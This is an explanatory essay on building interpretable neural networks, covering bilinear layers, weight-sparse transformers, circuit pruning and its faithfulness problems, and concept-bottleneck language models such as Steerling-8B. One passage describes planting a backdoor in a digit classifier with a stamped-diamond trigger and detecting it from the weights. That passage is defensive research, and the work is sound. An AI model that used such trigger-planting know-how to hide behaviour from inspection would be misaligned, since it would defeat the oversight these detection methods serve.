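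They also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights and uses SwiGLU. The activation function in SwiGLU is Swish, *x* × sigmoid(β*x*), usually with β = 1. At β = 0 the sigmoid is ½ for every input, so the function becomes *x*/2 and the layer is bilinear. They gradually lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of training, then continued training for another 280 million. The converted model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same extra training without the change, and the gap was still shrinking.

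A difference of 0.05 isn't trivial. In Elhage and colleagues' experiments, a change of 0.01 corresponded to a change of about 5% in model size, although losses on different datasets are only roughly comparable. But 400 million tokens is tiny compared with the 3 trillion on which TinyLlama was originally trained.

### Several layers at once

The eigenvector method quickly becomes unwieldy with more than one bilinear layer. Each eigenvector in the last layer is treated as an output of the layer before it, where it has its own full set of eigenvectors. In a two-layer network with 300 eigenvectors per output, a single digit has 300 × 300 = 90,000 eigenvectors in the first layer. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg concluded that this approach is unlikely to be useful for very large models.

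Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, found a way around this for small networks. One bilinear layer multiplies pairs of inputs, two layers can multiply four inputs together, and three can multiply eight. The network is a polynomial no matter how many layers it has, so researchers can analyze it as a single mathematical object. Their algorithm ranks the directions at each stage by how much they matter to the whole network and removes the lowest-ranked ones.

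The researchers tested the algorithm on a three-layer network that reads digits in photographs of house numbers. It could remove about 70% of the network's dimensions without any loss of accuracy. Each layer seemed to use between 83 and 229 dimensions when analyzed alone, but only 2 to 13 when the researchers took the other layers into account. The first two layers did little more than add up simple patterns, and nearly all of the multiplication that mattered happened in the third. An analyst who studied each layer separately would have missed this. The paper's summary describes accuracy as equal to that of ordinary networks, but its results for one to four layers are 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points below those of ReLU networks.

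Treating a whole transformer this way also requires changing attention, which normally uses a softmax to set how much each token draws on the others. *Bilinear attention* instead computes two sets of scores and multiplies them together. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained four language models with about 500 million weights to compare the possible combinations. Replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer made almost no difference. The model with both bilinear layers and bilinear attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss.

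These results are quite uncertain. The bilinear models did much worse at a smaller size, which Riggs attributes to borrowed code whose settings suited ordinary attention at that size. Bilinear attention also added about 10% more weights, and the comparison assumed that both kinds of attention run equally fast. Riggs estimates that the fully bilinear design is between 15% worse and 10% better than the standard one. He doubts that anyone would use it for the most capable models if it turned out to be 50% worse at large scale, although it might still be useful for narrow tasks such as driving, where reliability matters more than breadth.

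### Comparing networks by their weights

Bilinear models also make it possible to check whether two networks compute the same thing. This is hard to tell from the weights of an ordinary network, because different weights can produce the same outputs. The same is true of a bilinear layer, where swapping *W* and *V* changes both matrices but not the output. But the swap doesn't change the symmetric matrix *Q*, and two layers with the same *Q* for every output compute the same function.

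*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) extended this to networks with several layers. Its score, tensor similarity, is 1 only if the two networks' outputs are identical up to a positive factor. The score measures how well the outputs would agree on average over random inputs, but an analyst can calculate it exactly from the weights without running either network.

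To test tensor similarity, the researchers planted a backdoor in a house-number classifier by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training pictures and labelling them all as 9. The trained network read 96% of stamped pictures as a 9, while its accuracy on normal pictures was not unusual. The researchers measured how sharply each method separated versions of the network saved before the attack from those saved after it. Comparing outputs on normal pictures gave a difference of only 0.09. Tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 when they looked only at the weights behind the score for 9. Comparing outputs on stamped pictures gave 0.62, but someone looking for a backdoor wouldn't know to stamp them.

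Ordinary networks don't seem to allow this, and it could be valuable for safety, because tests on sample inputs can always miss the one input that triggers bad behaviour. But an inspector would need an earlier, clean version of the network for comparison. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are better at showing that a network has changed than at identifying which parts are responsible. The largest model they examined was a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention.

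Nobody seems to have reverse engineered a complete bilinear language model, even one as small as the smallest GPT-2. Few people have tried, and Riggs guessed that only four or five researchers were working on the problem full time. Each bilinear layer can be described exactly, which removes one obstacle, but the description has millions of coefficients and still has to be simplified before anyone can understand it.

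Adoption is another obstacle. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that deployed models still use gated layers with an activation function, and concludes that using a bilinear layer requires training a model from scratch. The TinyLlama experiment suggests that converting an existing model might take less compute. Some of the same researchers have begun to apply the mathematics to ordinary models after training. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) use squared directions like those in the eigenvector formula to look for features in Qwen 3.5, a standard language model. They found one feature that responds to years and another that responds to places in the United States.

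## The case for removing most of the weights

Softmax linear units and bilinear layers are attractive because they perform about as well as ordinary layers. In a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI dropped the requirement to match ordinary performance and trained language models in which almost every weight is zero. The models are very inefficient, but some of their circuits are small enough to draw in full on a whiteboard.

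Under the superposition hypothesis, a dense network is a compressed version of a much larger network with few connections. If so, designers could try to train the larger network directly. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few places can't easily spread a concept over many others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls this approach a very ambitious bet.

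The TopK function from the previous section limits how many neurons are active at once, whereas removing weights limits how many other neurons each neuron can affect. According to Gao's note *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the main advantage of removing weights is the certainty that a zero weight can't carry a side effect from one feature to an unrelated one.

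### Training a network with few connections

Each entry in a token's vector is a *channel*. In an ordinary model, every neuron reads from every channel and writes to every channel. Gao and colleagues remove most of these connections during training:

1. The model starts out dense, and a standard optimizer updates all its weights.
2. After each update, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction.
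3. This fraction shrinks steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains.
4. The program also applies a version of TopK to the activations, keeping the largest quarter at each point in a layer.

For example, suppose a matrix has four weights and may keep two. If an update produces (0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.05), the program changes this to (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0). The optimizer still computes a change for every weight, including the zeros, so a removed connection can return. If the next update gives (0.85, 0.02, 0.3, 0.35), the fourth weight replaces the third, and the result is (0.85, 0, 0, 0.35). Real updates change the weights much less than this.

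Removing weights also lets the designer widen the network without increasing the number of nonzero weights. A dense matrix that connects 1,000 channels to 1,000 neurons has a million nonzero weights. A matrix that connects 10,000 channels to 10,000 neurons also has a million if only 1 in 100 is nonzero, but each neuron has 100 inputs instead of 1,000. The wider network has more neurons, so more concepts can each have their own.

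One part of the model stays dense. It is a table that lists, for each token, how likely every other token is to come next, and the model adds these scores to its output. The researchers allowed this because the table is easy to understand and means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

### The smallest circuit for a task

All the models were trained on Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program. In one, the right choice depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string, because programmers add to a set with ".add" and to a string with "+=".

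For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it alone, called a *circuit*. A circuit is made of *nodes*, which are single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, or points where a layer reads or writes one channel. Each node has a switch that, when off, freezes the node at its average activation over the training data, so it can't pass on any information about the current text. A second round of training adjusts only the switches, minimizing the error on the task plus a penalty for each node that is still on. The goal is to find the fewest nodes that reach a loss of 0.15, which means roughly that the circuit gives the right answer a probability of 86%.

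Averaged over the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Switching off only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the 16-fold difference may arise because the researchers measure circuit size by counting edges. In a dense model, nearly every possible connection is an edge, so a sparse model would have fewer edges even if its circuits contained just as many nodes.

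### Closing a string

Python programmers can put text between single or double quotation marks, as long as both ends match. The model's circuit for choosing the closing mark has two steps.

First, two neurons near the input respond to the token that opens the string. One detects quotation marks and is positive for both single and double marks. The other classifies them and is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

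Second, an attention head in a later layer copies the classification to the end of the string. An attention head computes a *query* for the current token, and a *key* and a *value* for each token so far. It multiplies the query by each key, turns the products into shares with a softmax, and uses these shares to average the values. In this circuit, the query, key and value are single numbers. The key comes from the detector, the value from the classifier, and the query is a positive constant.

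Suppose the text so far is `print("hello there`, split into the four tokens `print`, `("`, `hello` and `there`. If the keys are 0, 1, 0 and 0 and the query is 6, the products are 0, 6, 0 and 0, and the softmax gives `("` more than 99% of the attention. Its value is 1, so the head outputs about 1, which makes a closing double quotation mark more likely. If the string opened with a single quotation mark instead, the value and the output would be about −1, and the model would close the string with a single quotation mark.

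The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, including the 9 in the circuit, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that an analyst could understand the circuit without starting from a particular task. They also tested the claim that the query is constant. Fixing the query at one value throughout the training data increased the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as removing it did.

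### Counting brackets

A second circuit decides whether to end a Python list with one closing bracket or two. Two are needed when the list is inside another list. The circuit works as follows:

1. The token for an opening bracket sets three channels, which an attention head combines into a bracket detector.
2. The head pays almost equal attention to every token, so its output is the average of the detector over the text so far. The model uses this average as a measure of how deeply the lists are nested.
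3. A head two layers later compares the average with a threshold. This head has an *attention sink*, a fixed quantity that competes with the tokens for attention. If the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. If the average is high, the head makes two closing brackets more likely.

Averaging is an unreliable way to count. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a simple list with 1 in 10 has an average of 0.1, so the model gets both right. But a nested list with 2 opening brackets in 20 tokens also has an average of 0.1, so the model should mistake it for a simple list and close it with one bracket. A stray opening bracket in a comment above a simple list should cause the opposite mistake by raising the average to 0.2.

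Gao and colleagues tested both predictions, and both kinds of text caused the model to make errors. Long lists caused errors even in the complete model, with no nodes switched off, and in dense models of similar ability. I find these results more convincing than the circuit's small size, since a wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict such specific errors.

The diagram of this circuit shows 7 nodes and 4 edges, but it leaves out a good deal. The six channels the researchers describe have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components they left out have another 1,217. The researchers also merged parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate, which can hide superposition if done carelessly. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without examples of the task.

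The third circuit they studied tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place again and retrieve the type. The researchers only partly understood this circuit. They had chosen all three circuits because they looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day. That was in addition to an automated search that ran the pruning procedure 256 times for each task. They did not explain the circuits for the other 17 tasks by hand.

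### How pruning can mislead

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges, so the advantage of sparse models doesn't depend entirely on counting edges.

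However, Drori also found that pruning can produce a neat circuit that doesn't match what the model does. One test used a nonsensical task in which the model had to write "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got it right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

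The search can switch off nodes in a combination that creates a mechanism the complete model doesn't use. In one circuit, an attention head spread its attention evenly over the sentence, but in the complete model it focused on the name. Some nodes also changed meaning. One responded to female names in the pruned model and to male names in the complete model.

The most worrying test involved sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A model can choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's. Both rules work when a sentence contains one male and one female name, as every example Drori used for pruning did. When both names have the same gender, only the first rule works. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it must have used something like the first rule. Drori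 ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs followed the second rule and almost always failed when the names had the same gender.

Drori blames the pruning method rather than sparse training. Drori also set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao's method freezes them at their averages, because zeroing gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though those circuits would have needed about 100 nodes just to choose between "he" and "she". A commenter on the post suggested a stricter test in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which supposedly irrelevant nodes to switch off.

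Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet the strictest standards of faithfulness. The bracket circuit is less vulnerable to Drori's objection than most, because its explanation correctly predicted errors in the complete model. Circuits that only passed the pruning test don't have this support.

### Explaining single weights

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether a short description could cover everything a weight does. They used sparse models from Gao and from Drori, and two dense models for comparison.

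They set each weight in their sample to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model used those places to write up to 100 candidate rules, each a short program for predicting when the weight matters. One rule, for example, was that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a rule, the researchers deleted the weight and then restored it only where the rule applied. Suppose that deleting the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the effect, and restoring it only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens, because otherwise a rule that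 always applied would pass.

The researchers then checked the rules on new text. These are the percentages of nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Original text | One new sample | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

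The ICML abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) reports the higher pass rates, which come from a single new sample. The strictest test gives lower rates but a larger gap between sparse and dense models. The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which were trained on the same text, and the sparse one's rate is about six times as high. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with a large effect on the loss passed the strictest test.

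Looking at single weights can reveal detail that a neuron's activation doesn't show. In Gao's model, the rules for one neuron's nine nonzero input weights separate one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, although the neuron seems simply to detect numbers. A neuron in Drori's model fires on verbs of speech, such as "whispered". Some of its weights respond to those verbs, while others suppress the neuron after verbs of thought, such as "believed".

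Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still failed the strict test. Some may have had a simple role that the rules couldn't express because rules could use only nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token and 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight, since a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. The pass rate also varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the ranking of the four models stayed the same. A rule also predicts only when a weight matters, so an analyst would still have to work out what the weight contributes.

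### Size against sparsity

Gao and colleagues found that setting more weights to zero in a model with a fixed total number of weights made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. A wider model has more possible positions for its connections, and each neuron has fewer of them.

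Two of their other results are less encouraging. Training on more data improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Sparser weights also seemed to make individual nodes harder to describe. When the researchers replaced each node's activation with one of two values, in effect "on" and "off", circuits lost less performance if they came from models with *more* nonzero weights and the same total size. The sparsest models have the smallest wiring diagrams, but an analyst may therefore need to explain how strongly a node is active as well as when. For example, the nesting measure in the bracket circuit has different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

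Sparse models still have polysemantic nodes. In the circuits for more complex tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that much wider models might fix this, but they also think a little superposition may be useful to a network.

### What it costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability.

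Much of the problem is hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second with these units but only about 60 trillion with its other units. When nonzero weights are scattered irregularly, the processor has to either multiply blocks that are almost all zeros or use the slower units. Special hardware could help, but Gao and colleagues argue that it could never handle scattered weights as efficiently as solid blocks, because sending each weight to its own destination takes extra wiring, which leaves less room on the chip for arithmetic.

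Training is also inefficient. The program has to compute an update for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which ones to keep. Many neurons stop responding to any input, which wastes capacity.

The researchers could not keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In November 2026, a year after the work first appeared, Barez and colleagues still listed this limit and the amount of computing required as the main open problems.

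### Specimens and bridges

According to Gao's summary of the work, the team mainly hopes to train one fully understood sparse model of moderate ability, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They don't propose to build the most capable models this way, but if sparse and dense transformers learn similar circuits, researchers could study the sparse model to find out what to look for in more capable ones. A sparse model at GPT-3's level is a long way off, since GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, thousands of times more than the largest sparse models that have stayed readable.

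A smaller model can be useful for testing tools. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. They restricted activations instead of weights, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at once. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could predict with 87% accuracy whether the neuron would fire, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. Since the researchers knew which neurons the model used, they could check whether other methods recovered them. The directions found by a sparse autoencoder had an average similarity of 0.47 to the true ones. A *transcoder*, which learns to imitate a layer's calculation instead of reproducing its output, reached 0.71.

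Gao and colleagues also tried to connect a sparse model directly to a dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of *bridges*, which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back at every layer. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions in hybrid runs, where one model processes the text up to some layer and the other runs the remaining layers.

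An analyst can then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model. The researchers tested this on two four-layer models. In the first experiment, they gave the models a string that began with a double quotation mark and set the sparse model's quote classifier to its value for a single quotation mark. The translated change made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In the second, they changed a node that shows whether a line of code began with a word such as "while", which calls for a colon at the end. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

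The researchers chose both nodes by hand and call the results preliminary. The experiments suggest that the dense model represents these two features in a way the bridge can translate. They don't show that the dense model computes them by the same steps as the sparse model, which an analyst would need to know before using the sparse model to explain the dense one.

### Whether sparse and dense models share circuits

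There is some evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. Gao and colleagues found that the same tokens are hard for both to predict, and that the correlation in difficulty is about as high as between two dense models that started from different random weights. The dense models also made the same mistake as the sparse ones on long lists. But models can have difficulty with the same inputs for different internal reasons.

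Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, made a more direct comparison. They trained models to predict the next step of simple logical proofs, then extracted circuits from a dense model and from one in which 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was low, and sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections. It was high for the ten most important attention heads, but much of that came from how their program broke ties between heads with equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. Their sparse model is also much denser than Gao's, so the comparison is weak evidence about the sparsest models.

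*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-2 after further training that limited which tokens each attention head could draw on. The important heads overlapped only partly with the original model's, though more than chance would predict. The paper treats this partial overlap as a sign of success because the aim was to reorganize the computation into something simpler, but it is a drawback for someone who wants to understand the original model.

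### Making a finished network sparse

Removing weights from an existing network would take much less compute than training a sparse one from scratch, and engineers already do it to save memory. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether it also simplifies the circuits of an image classifier. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, retrained the rest, and found the nodes behind the decision for each of 100 classes.

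The circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than before, but only because the pruning had removed weights everywhere. They needed slightly more nodes than the original circuits, which used 15% of all nodes on average, and shared just as many nodes with one another. This suggests that a network's computation becomes simpler only if the network learns with few connections. But Zhang removed a far smaller share of the weights than Gao and colleagues did, and from a different kind of model, so when the weights were removed may not be the only reason the results differ.

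Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, had more success by rewriting the weights instead of deleting them. They replace a dense matrix with two sparse ones whose product approximates it. This creates a new set of units between the two matrices, and each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. An analyst can switch these units off one at a time, as in Gao's pruning.

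When the replacements were equally accurate, circuits made of these units needed fewer edges than circuits made of transcoders, and fitting the units took less than 1% as much data. The method worked on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion weights. After some further training, it also worked on all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of the smallest GPT-2 at once. But replacing one matrix in a large model leaves the rest of the model dense, and the new units may still mean nothing to a person even when they have few edges.

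Some circuits in dense models may already be small enough to reverse engineer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether an ordinary language model, with no extra training, matched a verb to its subject.

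## The case for fixing in advance what the units mean

A weight-sparse network has fewer connections to trace, but an analyst still has to find out what each neuron represents. A designer can try to avoid that work by deciding before training what each unit will represent, such as wing color or legal language. Supporters of this approach think people should build models to be understandable from the start, because an explanation produced afterwards may be wrong.

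### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this view in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argued that, contrary to a common belief, an understandable model need not be less accurate for many high-stakes tasks. She was thinking of tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age, blood pressure or number of past arrests. On well-prepared data of this kind, she wrote, neural networks and other complex methods often do no better than a short list of rules.

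Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its formula is secret and can draw on more than 130 pieces of information. She compared it with three rules that predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

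She also gave a general reason to expect this. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that one of them is simple. She argued that if a complex model is explained afterwards, any explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it somewhere, or else people could use the explanation instead.

The argument is much weaker for photographs and text, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin thought interpretable networks were possible for images too, but had fewer examples of them. One way to extend her argument is to have a network first turn each picture into a table of meaningful columns, and then make the decision from the table.

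### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their tasks was to identify 200 species of birds:

1. People label each training photograph with its species and with 112 simpler properties, or *concepts*, such as the color of the wings and the shape of the beak.
2. An image network learns to predict the concepts, with one output unit for each.
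3. A single layer of weighted sums predicts the species from those 112 numbers. It never receives the photograph.

In a second task, the model graded arthritis in knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The researchers compared three ways to train the two parts: training both at once (*joint*), training the second part on the first part's predictions (*sequential*), and training the second part on the correct concept labels (*independent*).

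| | Knee X-rays: typical error in the grade | Birds: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.44 | 17.5% |
| Joint | 0.42 | 19.9% |
| Sequential | 0.42 | 24.3% |
| Independent | 0.44 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck cost nothing on the X-rays, but on birds it raised the error rate by between 2 and 7 percentage points.

In return, a user can correct the model. If a doctor notices that it has missed a bone spur, she can change the number for bone spurs and let the second part recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by filling in the correct labels, and correcting two concepts reduced the typical error on X-rays from just over 0.4 to about 0.3. A user can't correct an ordinary network this way because she doesn't know which numbers to change.

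However, only the last step of such a model is easy to read. The bird model finds its concepts with Inception-v3, a successor to the network with the neuron for cats and cars. An analyst can see that the model chose a species because it detected red wings, but she would have to reverse engineer an ordinary vision network to find out how it detected them.

### Units that carry more than their labels

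Even the last step can be misleading, because a concept unit usually produces a number between 0 and 1, and the extra decimal places can carry information. Suppose two species both have red wings. After training, the unit might output 0.91 for the first species and 0.97 for the second. A person reads both numbers as "yes, red wings", but the final layer can use the difference to tell the species apart. Researchers call this *concept leakage*.

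*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a June 2026 report from Guide Labs, which builds such models, gives the example of a unit labeled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The arithmetic would still give the correct size of the unit's contribution to an answer, but the label would not fully describe that contribution.

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. They trained concept units for "is a 4" and "is a 5", then used only those units to decide whether other digits were odd or even. The correct answers for those other digits were always "no" and "no", which can't distinguish odd from even. But the second part of the model did much better than chance, because the units' exact values depended on what each digit looked like.

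The simplest fix for leakage is to round each concept to 0 or 1, which removes the decimal places but also keeps the model from expressing doubt. Another is to train the two parts independently, so that the second part sees only correct labels and never learns to use the hidden information. On birds, the error rate was about 4 percentage points higher with independent training than with joint training, so some of the joint model's accuracy may have come from leakage. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) argued that models leak partly because the list of concepts leaves out something the task needs. They added a separate channel for the missing information so that the named units no longer had to carry it, but nobody has named what the channel contains.

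### Backpacks and codebooks

This is harder to do for language, because no short list of concepts covers everything people write about. Two designs from 2023 instead fixed the form of a model's units and let training determine their meanings.

*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) gives every word in the vocabulary 16 *sense vectors*. To predict the next word, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far, each multiplied by a weight that can't be negative. It then compares the sum with a vector for each possible next word. Context can change how much a sense counts, but a sense that favors "Apple" does so in every sentence. This makes edits predictable. When the researchers changed the senses of "MacBook" to favor "HP" over "Apple", the model wrote as though HP made the MacBook.

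A Backpack with 170 million weights predicted text about as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million. Most of the Backpack's weights belong to a transformer of that same size, which computes how much each sense should count. An analyst can read what the senses do, but the transformer's computation is as opaque as before.

In *Codebook Features* (2023), Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman added a *codebook*, a fixed list of vectors, to each layer of trained transformers. The layer's output has to be the sum of a few vectors from the list, so each state becomes a short set of code numbers. After further training, models with up to 410 million weights did only modestly worse than before. They found codes for months of the year and for negative emotions, and could change the topic of the text by switching codes on. Codebooks make the state readable at every layer instead of only at the end,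 but people have to work out what each code means after training, and the weights that turn one layer's codes into the next layer's are still dense.

### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

By 2025, researchers were building language models with concepts named in advance, but most of the lists were short. Guide Labs mentions a list for news articles with categories such as sport, business and technology. In February 2026, the company released its own model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and 33,732 named concepts.

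No suitable list of concepts existed, so Guide Labs had language models produce one:

1. A language model read 44 million short passages and described each with about a dozen tags. This produced 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, named the rest and merged duplicates.
3. A smaller model learned to assign the resulting concepts to any passage, and labeled all 1.5 trillion tokens of the training text.

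The company tested whether the names made sense to people. It showed participants words typical of a concept, and they judged the words a recognizable concept in 55% of responses and incoherent in 17%. Other people then rated possible names without knowing where they came from. The automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72. This is a good result, but the second test covered only 34 concepts.

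Steerling is a *diffusion* language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and writes text in blocks of 64 tokens instead of one token at a time. The concepts enter after its last transformer layer. There the model splits its state for each token into three parts:

state = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual

Each concept has its own vector, which the model multiplies by the concept's activation, a number between 0 and 1. The 101,196 discovered concepts work like the named ones but have no labels, so training determines what they represent. The residual is the part of the state that the concepts don't account for. Since the model's final step only takes weighted sums, each token's score is also a sum of contributions from the concepts and the residual. If "Risk and Danger" has an activation of 0.9 and its vector adds 2 points to the score of "stocks" at full strength, it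 contributes 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points. If the other concepts add 0.5 and the residual adds 0.2, the total is exactly 2.5.

The training labels mark whether a concept occurs in a passage, but not at which token. The model therefore computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once. If a passage has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.84, and training compares this with the label. A separate penalty discourages the discovered concepts from duplicating the named ones.

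To limit leakage, Guide Labs used a gradual version of independent training. The model starts with the correct concept labels in place of its own predictions, then uses its own predictions more and more often. The company tested two versions of a smaller model, one with half of its predictions replaced by correct labels for the rest of the run and one with none replaced. Both predicted text equally well, but training without the correct labels evidently drifts away from them. When a language model rated how well the words that each concept favored matched its name, the version with correct labels reached about 3.7 out of 5, while the one without them stalled near 2.6.

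### What the labels cost

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, describes the model as competitive with others trained on several times as much data. The later report compares it with open models on seven benchmarks. Averaging the five general ones and the two mathematical ones separately gives:

| Model | General | Mathematics | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 61.8 | 26.2 | 51.6 |
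| Llama 2 7B | 64.0 | 8.7 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 64.3 | 11.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.1 | 32.4 | 60.0 |
| LLaDA 8B (also a diffusion model) | 66.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 76.9 | 43.3 | 67.3 |

Steerling's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from mathematics, which Guide Labs emphasized in the last 150 billion of the model's 1.35 trillion training tokens. Every model that scored higher than Steerling used more computing power, so the table can't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts.

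Training the same model with and without concepts is a better test. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) did this at three sizes for both diffusion models and ordinary next-token models. The accuracy curves nearly overlapped, and the paper called interpretability a "fixed tax" that doesn't grow with the model. The 2026 report reached the same conclusion from a larger set of runs. The concept module makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but 4% of Steerling, because the list of concepts stays the same length while the rest of the model grows.

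This is encouraging, but the largest of these runs used about 1/250 as much computing power as Steerling. A curve fitted to the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. These comparisons also leave out the effort of labeling the training text.

Performance would have suffered more if Guide Labs had kept its original design, which had no residual. In the version that Ismail and colleagues described, the final layer received only the two concept parts, so every prediction had to pass through concepts. The 2026 report describes a test of this design on a model with about a billion weights. Without the residual, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, leveled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and the model predicted text much worse throughout.

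The residual is defined as the state minus the two concept parts, so the three add up to exactly the original state. The final layer of the finished model therefore receives the same numbers it would have received without the concept module. Only training pushes information into the concepts, partly by randomly removing the residual so that the model learns not to depend on it.

### How much the named concepts explain

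Guide Labs reports that the concepts account for 87.6% of Steerling's predictions and the residual for the rest. The company deserves credit for measuring the unexplained part, whereas softmax linear units could hide features in weak activations that an analyst would easily overlook. But there are two reasons to be careful with the figure.

Steerling-8B combines named and discovered concepts, and three quarters of them are discovered. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some of the discovered ones: British spelling, typing errors, broken characters, and the word "you" in six languages. These are reasonable concepts, but researchers had to work out what they meant after training, just as they would for an ordinary network.

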